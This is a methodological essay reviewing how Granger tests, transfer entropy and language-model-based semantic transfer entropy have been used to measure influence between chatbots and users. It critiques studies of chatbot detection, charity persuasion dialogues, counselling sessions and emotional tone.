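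Conversations also differ in their usual scores. Suppose one user is always gloomy and gets gloomy replies, while another is always cheerful and gets cheerful ones. In a panel with a single constant, the AI's last score improves the forecast of the user's next message because it helps show which user is writing. Giving each conversation its own constant removes this false link. In short conversations, however, separate constants tend to underestimate the effect of a speaker's own past messages, which can also bias the estimate for the other speaker.

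As a compromise, Mehta and colleagues let each person have their own baseline and strength of influence, but assume that these values follow a normal distribution across people. Someone with little data then gets an estimate closer to the group average.

An average can still hide large differences between pairs. *Emotional Interdependence and Well-Being in Close Relationships* tested 50 couples separately and found that one partner's emotions significantly predicted the other's in only 18 of them. In nine of those couples the man's emotions predicted the woman's but not the reverse, in seven only the woman's predicted the man's, and in two the prediction went both ways. In some couples, one partner's good mood predicted a worse mood in the other. If chatbot users vary as much, a pooled estimate near zero could come from averaging people the AI cheers up with people it upsets.

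### ChatbotID

The most direct use of Granger's test on conversations with an AI comes from research on detecting chatbots. *ChatbotID* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) aims to detect whether a participant in a dialogue is a person or a language model. Scammers can use chatbots to pose as people, and most detectors work on whole documents, not conversations.

The researchers scored the sentiment of each message, meaning how positive or negative it was. They then ran Granger tests in both directions on 200 dialogues from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations in English. They used statsmodels with a maximum lag of 5. The average p-values were:

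| Dialogue | From first speaker to second | From second speaker to first |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Human user and AI | 0.03 | 0.45 |

Yi and colleagues concluded that two humans influence each other, while a human influences a chatbot without being influenced in return. If that were true of chatbots in general, there would be less reason to worry that they steer their users.

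#### How well the detector works

The researchers used this pattern to train a detector by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. The model learned to label a dialogue as human or chatbot, to spot problems such as false statements and incoherent reasoning, and to predict which Granger tests were significant. Once trained, the detector reads a dialogue once and doesn't run the tests.

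It was the most accurate detector on all four dialogue collections that Yi and colleagues used, with 82.8 percent accuracy on DailyDialog, 82.2 percent on PersonaChat, 87.4 percent on MultiWOZ and 84.6 percent on Taskmaster-1. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.2 percentage points on PersonaChat to about 6 on Taskmaster-1. In a separate comparison on DailyDialog, a model that learned only to label the dialogues reached 63.2 percent. Adding the Granger results to its training raised this to 71.0 percent, and also adding the language problems raised it to 80.2 percent.

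Accuracy also rose with the length of the dialogue:

| Turns | DailyDialog | PersonaChat | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.1% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| 6–10 | 75.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| 10–15 | 83.4% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| 15+ | 86.8% | 87.0% | 89.2% |

Yi and colleagues explain that a short dialogue has too little history to establish a stable pattern of influence. A longer dialogue also contains more chatbot text to recognize, which could produce the same rise. The researchers filtered out dialogues below a minimum length, giving 20 turns as an example, but they do not explain how dialogues of one to five turns remained in the results. If a turn means a single message, 20 turns make only 10 turn pairs, too few for a test with a lag of 5.

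#### Users who never saw the replies

According to the paper's appendix, Yi and colleagues made the chatbot dialogues from conversations between two humans. They kept every message from the person in the user's role unchanged and used a language model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, to replace the other person's messages with new replies. The model's input for each reply was the conversation up to that point, including its own earlier replies.

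The users never saw the AI's replies. They had been answering another human, and their next messages were already fixed when the model wrote its own, so the AI could not have influenced them. The model did read the users' messages, so they could influence it. The one-way pattern therefore resulted from how the researchers built the dialogues.

The average p-value of 0.45 fits this explanation. When a series has no predictive value, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The average could be slightly lower here because of chance or because the dialogues were short. It could also be lower because the new replies resembled the original human ones, which the users had read. In that case, the AI's sentiment would predict the user's next message a little without affecting it.

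The result is a useful check on the method because the test correctly showed no sign of influence from AI to user, on average, where such influence was impossible, even though both sides of the dialogue shared a topic. But it provides no evidence about whether chatbots influence people who read their replies, since even a very persuasive chatbot could have produced the same kind of result in this setup.

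The detector may also have learned to spot mismatches between turns rather than a lack of influence. In a dialogue with replaced replies, a user may answer a question the AI never asked, or ignore one it did ask. These mismatches would help the detector in training but would be rarer in a real chat.

Yi and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of their construction method by testing the detector on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The detector reached 79.1 percent accuracy without training on that collection, which they took as proof that one-way influence is a genuine feature of such conversations. The result suggests that the detector can recognize real chatbot dialogues, but it could do so from the chatbot's wording, and a rival detector without Granger tests scored 78.4 percent. To support the claim about influence, they would have needed to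 report the Granger tests for WildChat, where the users did read the replies.

#### P-values and strength

Yi and colleagues also describe the influence between humans as stronger in the direction with a p-value of 0.01 than in the direction with 0.04. But a p-value also depends on the length of the log. If the invented mood log were twice as long, with 80 usable points and squared errors of 100 and 80, the AI's scores would still reduce the squared error by a fifth, but F would rise from 9.25 to 19.25 and the p-value would fall from 0.004 to below 0.0001.

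The numbering of turns could also explain the difference between the two humans. The equations in *ChatbotID* use only earlier turn pairs as predictors. If the first speaker opens each pair, the test from second speaker to first includes the message the first speaker is answering, but the test in the other direction leaves out the message the second speaker is answering. Two people who influenced each other equally could then produce a smaller p-value from second to first, the pattern Yi and colleagues found.

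A better comparison uses partial eta squared, the share of the remaining error that the other speaker's messages remove. This share is 0.2 for both versions of the mood log. *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* (2026), a study of people programming in pairs, calculates it for each direction within each group and takes the difference as the strength of the Granger link. For a chat log, the two shares are comparable only if both equations include the latest message. The log must also be long enough, because with 20 turn pairs and a lag of 5, even meaningless scores can remove more than half of the error.

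## Transfer entropy and the study of persuaders

A Granger regression detects only effects that a weighted sum of past scores can describe. Transfer entropy can also detect other forms of dependence, because it measures any fall in uncertainty. Goodall and colleagues have used a version of it to study people trying to change somebody's mind.

### Information beyond the user's own history

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *It's My Turn! Interpretable Methods Reveal Developmental Differences from Mother-Child Conversational Dynamics* (Dust, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used it to study turn-taking between 94 mothers and their two-year-olds. Knowing who had just spoken reduced the uncertainty about who would speak next from 1.25 bits to 1.21.

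Plain mutual information ignores what the analyst already knows. If a user holds an opinion for days at a time and the AI agrees throughout, the AI's replies share a lot of information with the user's next messages, but so do the user's own earlier messages. Transfer entropy counts only what the replies add. With a lag of 1, the transfer entropy from AI to user is:

T = H(Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ) − H(Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ, Aₜ)

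The vertical bar means "given". The formula takes the uncertainty about the user's next message given the user's last one, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the analyst also learns the AI's reply. The result is a conditional mutual information, written I(Uₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Uₜ), and not really an entropy, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

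Suppose an AI flips a fair coin at every turn to decide whether to endorse an idea, and the user copies the AI's last stance 90 percent of the time. Over a long log, the combinations occur with these frequencies:

| AI's reply | User's next message endorses | User's next message rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 45% | 5% |
| Rejects | 5% | 45% |

The user endorses the idea half the time. The user's last message does not help predict the next one, because each coin flip is independent of everything before it. The probabilities are therefore the same as in the earlier example of an endorsing reply, and the transfer entropy is again 0.53 bits. It is zero in the opposite direction, because the coin does not depend on the user.

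In this example, the 0.53 bits do come from influence, because nothing about the user can affect a coin. If the coin is replaced with an AI that always repeats the user's last stance, an analyst who knows Uₜ also knows Aₜ, so the transfer entropy from AI to user is exactly zero. This is true even if the user would have dropped the idea at the first sign of disagreement.

### The link with Granger's measure

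Barnett and colleagues derived their equivalence from the entropy of a normal variable, which is ½ log₂(2πe·v) bits for a variance of v. The difference between two such entropies depends only on the ratio of the variances:

T = ½ log₂(error variance without the AI's scores ÷ error variance with them)

If the AI's past scores reduce the error variance from 1.00 to 0.80, the transfer entropy is ½ log₂ 1.25, or 0.16 bits. The mood log with squared errors of 50 and 40 has the same ratio and therefore the same transfer entropy. Halving the error variance would give half a bit. The usual Granger measure is the natural logarithm of the same ratio, which is twice the transfer entropy in natural units.

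For normally distributed scores, transfer entropy finds nothing that a linear regression would miss. Barnett and colleagues note that a stationary process of this kind with normal variables is necessarily linear, so sensitivity to nonlinear patterns, which is why people often prefer transfer entropy, doesn't help. Transfer entropy does have an advantage with other kinds of data, such as yes/no labels or words.

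The two measures also understate a chatbot's influence when it closely mirrors its user. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) shows that in a linear system with two series, Granger's measure equals the size of the response that one series produces in the other, multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between them. An AI's replies might affect the user strongly enough to give a transfer entropy of 0.16 bits when they vary independently of the user's messages. If the AI instead mirrors the user so closely that their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the transfer entropy falls to 0.03 bits, although each reply affects the user as much as before.

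Adding control variables can lower Granger's measure further. In brain scans of ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the measure was 39 percent below the response when the model controlled only for the receiving region's own activity, and 73 percent below when it also controlled for all the other regions. With two series, an analyst can undo the loss by dividing the measure by 1 − ρ². But this correction becomes very unreliable as the correlation approaches 1, so it is least useful for the most sycophantic chatbots.

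### Estimates from short logs

The coin example used known probabilities, but with a real log an analyst has to estimate them by counting, and the resulting estimate of transfer entropy tends to be too high. If both speakers choose their stances by coin flip and the log supplies 40 messages to predict, the true transfer entropy is zero, but the average estimate is about 0.04 bits. Chance patterns in a short log look like information, and because an estimate from simple counts cannot fall below zero, there are no underestimates to offset the overestimates.

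Longer lags make this much worse. With a lag of 3, each speaker has eight possible recent histories, which makes 64 combinations. Forty messages cannot cover them all, and most of the combinations that do occur will occur only once and so seem to predict the next message perfectly.

Barnett and colleagues warned in 2009 that simple counting estimators often fail to converge on the correct value. They also knew of no general formula for how transfer entropy estimates vary by chance, so they had no equivalent of the F-test's p-value. Analysts commonly use surrogate data to get one. They keep the user's messages in order, shuffle the AI's replies, and recompute the transfer entropy, perhaps 999 times. If 20 of the shuffled logs have a transfer entropy at least as large as the real log's, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021. Subtracting the average shuffled value from the real value also removes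 much of the bias.

The shuffling method determines which explanations the comparison can rule out. Reordering the replies within a conversation destroys any gradual trend in them. If both speakers drift toward stronger belief, the real log may therefore show higher transfer entropy than its shuffled versions even if neither speaker influences the other. An analyst can instead pair the user's messages with replies from another conversation. This preserves each speaker's trend but removes the shared topic, so a high value could be due to the topic.

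Even very long records do not always solve the problem. Cattafesta and colleagues simulated ten million time steps and corrected their estimates by shuffling, but the results still differed from the theoretical values when a series closely resembled its own recent past. A belief that barely changes from one message to the next is such a series.

### A bit that belongs to neither party

Suppose an AI either accepts or challenges the user's position at random, and the user switches sides after every challenge:

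| User's last stance | AI's reply | User's next stance |
|---|---|---|
| For | Accepts | For |
| For | Challenges | Against |
| Against | Accepts | Against |
| Against | Challenges | For |

The user's next stance is a 50-50 guess if we know only their last stance or only whether the AI challenged it. Together, these two facts determine the next stance, so the transfer entropy from AI to user is 1 bit. A linear Granger test would not detect this influence, because challenges lead to "for" and "against" equally often.

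In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) used a pair of series with this structure, called exclusive-or, to argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. By flow they mean information caused solely by the other party's past. The 1 bit here depends on both parties' histories together. An analyst could equally start with the AI's replies, find that they predict nothing on their own, and then assign the whole bit to the user's own history.

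Their objection is to the word "flow", and the AI can still have influence. The user would have kept their position if the AI had accepted it instead of challenging it. But the AI does not steer, because its challenges push users toward whichever side they are not on, so the direction depends on the user. Transfer entropy can therefore reach 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no message, without any steering.

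James and colleagues also show the opposite error. A user might consult two chatbots, each of which answers yes or no at random, and feel confident only when the two agree. The transfer entropy from either chatbot to the user's confidence is zero, although together they determine it completely. An analyst who had the log of only one chatbot would find no sign that it affected the user's confidence.

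*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) examined how unusual exclusive-or is by going through all 16 ways of combining two yes/no inputs. Transfer entropy was correct for the six in which at most one input has an effect. In most of the others, where both inputs matter, it could assign different amounts of information to inputs with equal roles. For example, a user might endorse an idea only if both they and the AI endorsed it last time. If all four combinations are equally common, the user's own last message accounts for 0.31 bits and the AI's reply for 0.50, although the two have the same role in the rule.

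The imbalance arises because two parties can provide three kinds of information about a third thing: redundant information, which either party alone would supply; unique information, which only one supplies; and synergistic information, which appears only when the two are combined. James and colleagues explain that transfer entropy is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts. Conditioning on the user's past removes the redundant part, which is most of the information when an AI mirrors its user, and adds the synergistic part.

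They suggest that the unique part alone might be a good measure of flow, but note that researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it. James and Crutchfield later proposed intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out the synergistic part. According to *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017), if intrinsic transfer entropy has the same value as transfer entropy, synergy is not a concern.

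### From labels to whole messages

All the examples so far reduce each message to a score or a yes/no label. Semantic transfer entropy, which Goodall and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the actual words. It relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The formula for the flow from speaker Y to speaker X is:

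STE = average of [log p(X's message | everything earlier) − log p(X's message | everything earlier except Y's words)]

To calculate it for one message, the researchers give the model the whole conversation and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of X's message. They then repeat the calculation with Y's recent messages hidden. The difference measures how much those messages helped the model predict X's. The researchers divide it by the number of tokens and convert to base 2 to get bits per token. One bit per token means that the model gave a typical token in X's message twice the probability with Y's recent messages visible.

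For example, suppose somebody asks whether you have heard of a charity, and you reply in four tokens. If the model assigns your reply a probability of 1 in 2⁸ with the question in its context and 1 in 2¹⁴ without it, the question provides 6 bits of information about your reply, or 1.5 bits per token.

Goodall and colleagues use an attention mask to hide Y's recent messages without deleting them. Language models of this type use attention, which lets the prediction of each token draw on earlier tokens. The mask prevents the tokens of X's new message from drawing on Y's recent messages and leaves every other connection in place. The researchers chose masking because deleting a speaker's messages would change the position and internal representation of every later message.

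Some of Y's content can still reach the prediction indirectly despite the mask, because X's earlier messages stay visible and the model processed them with full access to Y's words. This leakage, which Goodall and colleagues acknowledge, would make the estimate too low.

An analyst also has to choose how far back the mask should reach. For the charity conversations described below, Goodall and colleagues tried every window from 1 to 25 turns. For each window, they subtracted the value obtained from three shuffled versions of the conversation, with the messages in random order. They smoothed the results and chose the smallest window that reached 95 percent of the peak, a window of 16 turns. Three shuffles are enough for a rough correction when choosing a window, but not for a significance test, since the smallest p-value they could give is 1/4. For the other two sets of conversations, the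 researchers used a window of 5 turns.

Using a language model avoids the problem of counting rare histories, because the model has already learned from a huge amount of other text. But the calculation gives the true transfer entropy only if the model's probabilities are right both with and without Y's words. Goodall and colleagues list this among the assumptions needed for a causal reading, along with stationarity and no hidden common causes. They concede that natural conversations may not be stationary, because they move from topic to topic. Where the assumptions are doubtful, they recommend calling the result "directed predictive coupling".

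They also explain that the measure is about predictability. It is called "semantic" only because the model learned from meaningful text, and the word does not refer to a theory of meaning. Values cannot be compared between models, because each model divides text into tokens differently and has its own errors.

### Rigid and flexible speakers

Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to three sets of conversations, none of them between a person and an AI. In the first set, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 3,000 dialogues of 20 turns about art, politics, food, science or morality. The two characters in each dialogue started with opposing positions, and the instructions made each of them either cognitively rigid or flexible.

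Flexible characters had a higher outgoing flow than rigid ones, 0.52 bits per token against 0.46. In dialogues with one character of each kind, the flow was 0.51 from flexible to rigid and 0.45 in the other direction. The difference is small, at 0.18 standard deviations, but highly statistically significant because there were so many dialogues. The difference also appeared with two other language models.

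This result is odd if the measure tracks influence. The instructions defined flexibility as the ability to adapt one's thinking to new information, so flexible characters should have been easier to influence and the flow into them should have been higher. Yet the listener's style made no difference in the main analysis (p = .920). The p-value for the same effect is .032 in the supplement, but the effect did not appear with the other two models. A rigid character who keeps repeating a position may offer few new words that help predict the answer.

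The dialogues also had no second participant to influence, because one model wrote both characters' lines in a single response. Goodall and colleagues present the experiment only as a demonstration that the measure responds to a known difference in style.

### Appeals for charity

The second set consists of conversations between people. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recruited pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly made one of each pair the persuader. The persuader received advice on persuasion and was asked to convince the other person, the persuadee, to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to donate.

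Wang and colleagues collected 1,017 dialogues and labeled the persuasion strategies in 300 of them. Goodall and colleagues analyzed those 300 with Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They found an average flow of 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the opposite direction. The flow from the persuader was larger in 98 percent of the conversations. Including the persuaders' words reduced the model's uncertainty about the persuadees' messages by roughly 30 percent, to about 4 bits per token.

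The imbalance was at least as clear with other models:

| Language model | Persuader to persuadee | Persuadee to persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.70 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.61 | 0.12 |

One coefficient in the supplement conflicts with these averages. It is for the listener's role in a regression on individual messages, and its sign implies that the flow into persuadees is lower. Since the averages agree across three models, a reversed label in the table seems the most likely explanation.

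#### Flow and donations

Persuadees who received more flow from the persuader were not more likely to donate, which suggests that flow does not measure successful persuasion. Goodall and colleagues used the flow, the persuader's use of practical information about donating, and the persuadee's age and personality to predict whether each persuadee donated. The coefficient for flow was −0.028 in log-odds (p = .837).

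A persuadee who received one standard deviation more flow had only about 3 percent lower odds of donating. The standard error of 0.137 gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 percent lower odds to 27 percent higher. The data are therefore consistent with a modest link in either direction but are evidence against a strong one. The flow was not significantly correlated with donation under any of the three models. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, and every p-value was above .06.

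The donation data may be unreliable. Goodall and colleagues report a mean donation of $39.74, but Wang and colleagues capped donations at the payment for the task and found an average of $0.35, so some of the amounts in Goodall and colleagues' newer analysis must be wrong. That analysis also counts 73 percent of persuadees as donors, compared with 54 percent in the whole collection. This gap could arise if some of the recorded amounts were promises made during the chat. Of 236 persuadees who agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised.

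These errors probably don't explain the null result. The regression used only whether somebody donated, so a few impossible amounts would not affect it much. In the same regression, practical information about donating predicted donation (p = .013), as Wang and colleagues had found. The donation data were therefore accurate enough to detect that link, though the regression showed none for flow.

A donation is an imperfect measure of influence. Some persuadees would have given without any appeal, and the study had no comparison group that received no appeal. A persuader might also have made a reluctant person more willing to donate without getting a donation. But the purpose of the conversation was to get a donation, so a measure that cannot distinguish persuaders who succeeded from those who failed is a poor guide to whether persuasion worked.

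#### Strategies

Most persuasion strategies went with less flow. The supplement compares conversations that used each strategy with those that did not, and gives the difference in standard deviations:

| Strategy | Difference in flow | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Personal story | −0.51 | < .001 |
| Citing the charity's credentials | −0.45 | .032 |
| Small request before a larger one | −0.40 | < .001 |
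| Practical information about donating | −0.39 | .003 |
| Logical argument | −0.30 | .010 |
| Asking whether the persuadee knows the charity | −0.26 | .023 |
| Emotional appeal | −0.14 | .224 |
| Setting an example by donating | −0.10 | .421 |
| Asking for views on the charity | 0.09 | .446 |
| Asking about personal experience | 0.11 | .353 |

The paper's main text gives p-values below .001 for credentials and practical information, but the table does not support those values. Because there are ten tests, the usual threshold of .05 should be divided by ten, and only the p-values for personal stories, small first requests and practical information fall below the resulting .005.

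Goodall and colleagues suggest that these strategies introduce self-contained material, such as a story about the persuader's family, which does little to predict what the persuadee will write next. They add that the strategies can still be effective. Practical information was the only strategy that predicted donations, and it was associated with lower flow.

Conversation length could also explain the pattern. A longer conversation is more likely to contain any given strategy at least once. Flow from the persuader was highest at the start and fell toward the middle, so longer conversations may have had lower averages whatever strategies the persuader used.

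### What the charity figure may measure

The large flow from persuaders may arise because they set the agenda. They introduce the charity, ask whether the other person knows it and propose a donation. The persuadee's next message is usually an answer, and answers are easy to predict from questions. For example, "I have heard about them" is far more likely after a question about a charity than without one. The reply would be just as predictable if the persuadee had already decided whether to give.

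Questions alone do not explain the imbalance, though. In a sample of five of these dialogues on Hugging Face, a website that hosts data sets, persuadees also ask many questions. One asks how many countries the charity works in, whether volunteers can join it and which companies support it. The persuader's answers should be predictable from these questions, yet the average flow from persuadees was only 0.05 bits per token.

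Part of the reason may be how the researchers divided the text. The 300 conversations contain 10,785 entries, or about 36 each. Wang and colleagues report an average of about ten turns per dialogue, or roughly 21 messages if each person writes once per turn, so the entries are probably sentences. When a persuader writes several sentences in a row, the later ones mainly continue the persuader's own text, which lowers the flow from the persuadee. Persuadees' consecutive sentences lower the flow from the persuader in the same way, but probably by less, because persuadees wrote shorter messages.

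#### A possible artifact of masking

Another possible explanation is that the persuader's words look informative partly because hiding them disrupts the model. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of their input, whatever those tokens are, and can make much worse predictions without them. The persuader speaks first in all five dialogues in the Hugging Face sample. If that is typical, hiding the persuader's messages also hides the opening tokens, while hiding the persuadee's messages leaves them visible.

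The supplement does not establish whether this happened, because it does not state who opened the 300 conversations or whether the model had a special start marker that stayed visible. Some of the results fit the idea. The mask reached back 16 entries, so it would have hidden the opening only during roughly the first half of a 36-entry conversation, and flow from the persuader fell between the start and the middle. In the synthetic dialogues, the researchers excluded the first five turns and used a window of 5, so the opening was visible for most of the analysis, and the flow was about half a bit in both directions. But both results could have other explanations. Persuaders may ask their most predictable questions early on, and two characters in a debate have more equal roles than a persuader and a persuadee.

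Another test by Goodall and colleagues shows that masking can severely distort results. They measured how much two premises in a student essay helped a model predict the claim they supported, once by deleting the premises and once by masking them. The result was 1.34 bits per token with deletion and 6.74 with masking. They attribute the difference to the masked text being longer, and argue that this problem cannot affect transfer entropy because both of its calculations use text of the same length. But according to their formulas, both calculations in the masked essay test also used text of the same length. The claim may instead have been hard to predict because the mask left the model with no earlier text to draw on.

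In the charity conversations, the persuadee's earlier messages remained visible, so any distortion would probably be smaller. Researchers could check this by starting every conversation with the same neutral sentence and never masking it. If the flow from persuaders stayed near 1.70, the opening tokens would not be the cause. PyPI's *Python Semantic Information Dynamics* page, which describes the free software for the method, lists a choice between masking and deletion for the essay measure but not for transfer entropy.

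Both explanations matter for chatbot logs, where the user normally writes first and asks most of the questions. The method could therefore measure a large flow from user to AI and a small one from AI to user, even when the chatbot is changing the user's mind.

### Good and bad counselling

The third set of conversations comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. Confronting clients or giving them unrequested advice goes against the method. Goodall and colleagues used 133 sessions, 110 high-quality and 23 low-quality, and predicted that therapists would dominate the low-quality ones.

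The flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones (p = .024). The net flow (therapist to client minus client to therapist) was 1.43 in low-quality sessions and 0.46 in high-quality ones (p = .017). By subtraction, the flow from client to therapist was about 0.19 in low-quality sessions and 0.30 in high-quality ones. The flow from therapist to client was therefore larger in both groups, but the exchange was more balanced in high-quality sessions.

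Repeating the analysis with other models gave the same direction:

| Language model | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.76 | 1.62 | .024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 1.75 | < .05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.60 | 1.19 | .055 |

This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's quirks, but all three comparisons use the same 23 low-quality sessions. Flow varied so much among these sessions that the standard deviation, 1.66, was larger than the average. The comparison also doesn't adjust for session length. If the low-quality sessions were shorter, the opening would make up more of each one, and the masking problem could raise their averages.

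Goodall and colleagues also looked at change talk, in which clients speak in favor of changing. Sessions with more flow from the therapist had slightly less change talk. The correlation was −0.18 (p = .044), so flow accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in change talk between sessions.

The flow from therapist to client includes resistance as well as agreement, so it does not by itself show that bad therapists steer their clients and good ones do not. Earlier research that Goodall and colleagues cite found that confrontation tends to make clients resist and argue for staying as they are. A client who answers "you have a drinking problem" with "I don't have a drinking problem" adds to the flow because the reply is very predictable. The therapist has influenced what the client wrote, perhaps while making the client less willing to change.

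## Emotion: does the chatbot's tone move the user's?

If a chatbot cheers up a sad user, the user's next messages will probably sound happier. Several research teams have therefore scored the tone of every message in a conversation and tested whether one speaker's tone predicts the other's. The most detailed of these studies found equally strong links in both directions. But errors in the scores could produce the chatbot-to-user link even if the chatbot had no effect.

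### Scoring the tone of a message

Some emotion scores rate how positive or negative a text sounds, and others rate how strongly it expresses one emotion, such as anger. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to rate each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller model, trained on labeled Reddit comments, that scores each emotion separately from 0 to 1. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures where it falls on a line from negative words to positive words.

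These methods all measure the tone a person expresses, which may differ from what they feel. "I'm fine, thanks" sounds mildly positive whether or not the writer is fine. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes customer-service chats in which human operators posed as a chatbot. The operators were told to lead each conversation to a positive, neutral or negative ending, but the ending they aimed for did not always match what the participant felt.

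Heffner and colleagues' data give a rough idea of the gap between the tone of people's messages and how happy they say they are. Their model predicts self-rated happiness from tone. For people whose data were not used to build the model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with average happiness, so tone accounted for about 22 percent of the variance between people. For individual conversations, the typical error was 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

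Short messages are especially hard to score. "Three years ago" has no tone of its own, but it is sad as an answer to "When did your mother die?" In the Heffner study, GPT-4 scored each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the grader, GPT-5.4, saw the conversation up to the message it was scoring. This helps with short answers, but a warm reply from the AI might lead the grader to read warmth into the user's answer, which would make the AI's tone appear to affect the user's.

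Kirk and colleagues checked their grader by having it score the same 50 conversations three times. For human users, agreement was at least 0.86 on every trait, where 1 is perfect. But a grader can make the same mistake three times, so consistent scores may still be wrong.

### Chatting and journaling

Heffner and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research. In the chat group, 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4 on random topics, such as gratitude, guilt or a time when someone hurt their feelings. In the comparison group, 193 people each wrote journal entries on thirteen topics, spending about a minute on each. Twelve of the topics had the same wording as in the chat group. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry.

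The chats took place in December 2023 and January 2024, so the model is much older than today's chatbots. It also had instructions to be an "empathic and therapeutic chatbot" and to help users explore their feelings. A chatbot with other instructions might behave differently.

The chatbot followed the user's tone but was more positive than the user in 90 percent of cases. Across whole conversations, the chatbot's tone was about 3.90 + 0.59 × the user's tone. A user whose messages averaged 2 would get replies averaging about 5.1, and a user at 8 would get replies at about 8.6.

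To study the order of these changes, Heffner and colleagues fitted a cross-lagged model with a lag of 1:

Uₜ = a + bUₜ₋₁ + cAₜ₋₁ + error

Aₜ = a′ + b′Aₜ₋₁ + c′Uₜ₋₁ + error

The weights b and b′ measure how far each speaker's tone carries over from that speaker's last message. The weights c and c′, the cross-lagged effects, link each speaker's tone to the other's last message. A Granger test uses the same regressions, but researchers who use cross-lagged models usually report the weights and not just an F-test. Conversations averaged 3.8 pairs of messages, and the weights were:

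| Score to predict | Weight on user's last score | Weight on chatbot's last score |
|---|---|---|
| User's tone | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Chatbot's tone | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Suppose two users send equally positive messages, but one gets a reply that is 2 points more positive. The model predicts that this user's next message will be 0.7 points more positive than the other user's. For both the user and the chatbot, the other speaker's last message had more weight in the prediction than their own.

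The two cross-lagged effects may be equal only because of how the researchers numbered the messages. If their t − 1 means the previous pair of turns, the equation for the chatbot leaves out the user message the chatbot is answering, and the estimate of 0.35 understates how closely the chatbot follows the user.

The weights also depended on the topic. The chatbot's last message accounted for 46.1 percent of the explained variance in the user's tone on positive topics and 68.6 percent on negative ones. These are shares of the variance that the two predictors explained together, not of the total variance. Heffner and colleagues concluded that chatbots have a greater impact on people discussing something negative.

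### How scoring errors can imitate influence

Suppose the chatbot has no effect on the user at all. The user has a hidden mood M, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and 80 percent of it carries over from one turn to the next. The chatbot picks up the mood from the conversation and replies in a similar tone. Both speakers' scores are then imperfect readings of the same mood:

Mₜ₊₁ = 0.8Mₜ + random change

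Uₜ = Mₜ + error with a variance of 0.5

Aₜ = Mₜ + error with a variance of 0.3

The best forecast of the user's next score is 0.8 times the best estimate of the current mood. To get that estimate, each score should count in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. The precision is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for the user's score and 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 for the AI's. The average mood also counts as a starting guess, with a precision of 1, so the total is 6.33. The weights in the forecast are therefore:

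User's last score: 0.8 × 2 ÷ 6.33 = 0.25

AI's last score: 0.8 × 3.33 ÷ 6.33 = 0.42

A regression on a long log would find these weights even though changing the AI's reply would not change the user's mood. The AI's score gets the larger weight because it is more accurate. Its weight would be zero only if the user's score contained no error.

If 66.5 percent of the mood carried over instead of 80 percent, the weights would be 0.21 and 0.35, the same as in Heffner and colleagues' model of the user's tone. Their result could therefore come from scoring errors or from real influence, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

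More data would not solve the problem. In the example with 80 percent, adding the AI's score reduces the squared error by about 10 percent, so F would be around 116 with 1,000 messages to predict, and higher in a longer log. Adding the user's earlier scores helps only a little, since even an unlimited number of them would lower the weight on the AI's last score only from 0.42 to 0.37.

The chatbot's replies could plausibly indicate the user's mood better than the user's own messages do. The users' first messages averaged 13 words, not counting common words such as "the", and GPT-4 scored each message in isolation. A reply such as "that sounds painful" makes the emotion explicit.

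Scoring errors could also explain the difference between topics. In the example, the AI has no influence on the user, but raising the error variance of the user's scores from 0.2 to 1.0 increases the AI's share of the explained variance from 46 to 67 percent. These shares are calculated with a standard method that averages over the order in which the predictors enter the model. For scoring errors to explain the difference, users' messages would have to be much harder to score on negative topics. That may be true when people mix painful memories with hopeful remarks, but Heffner and colleagues did not report scoring accuracy by topic.

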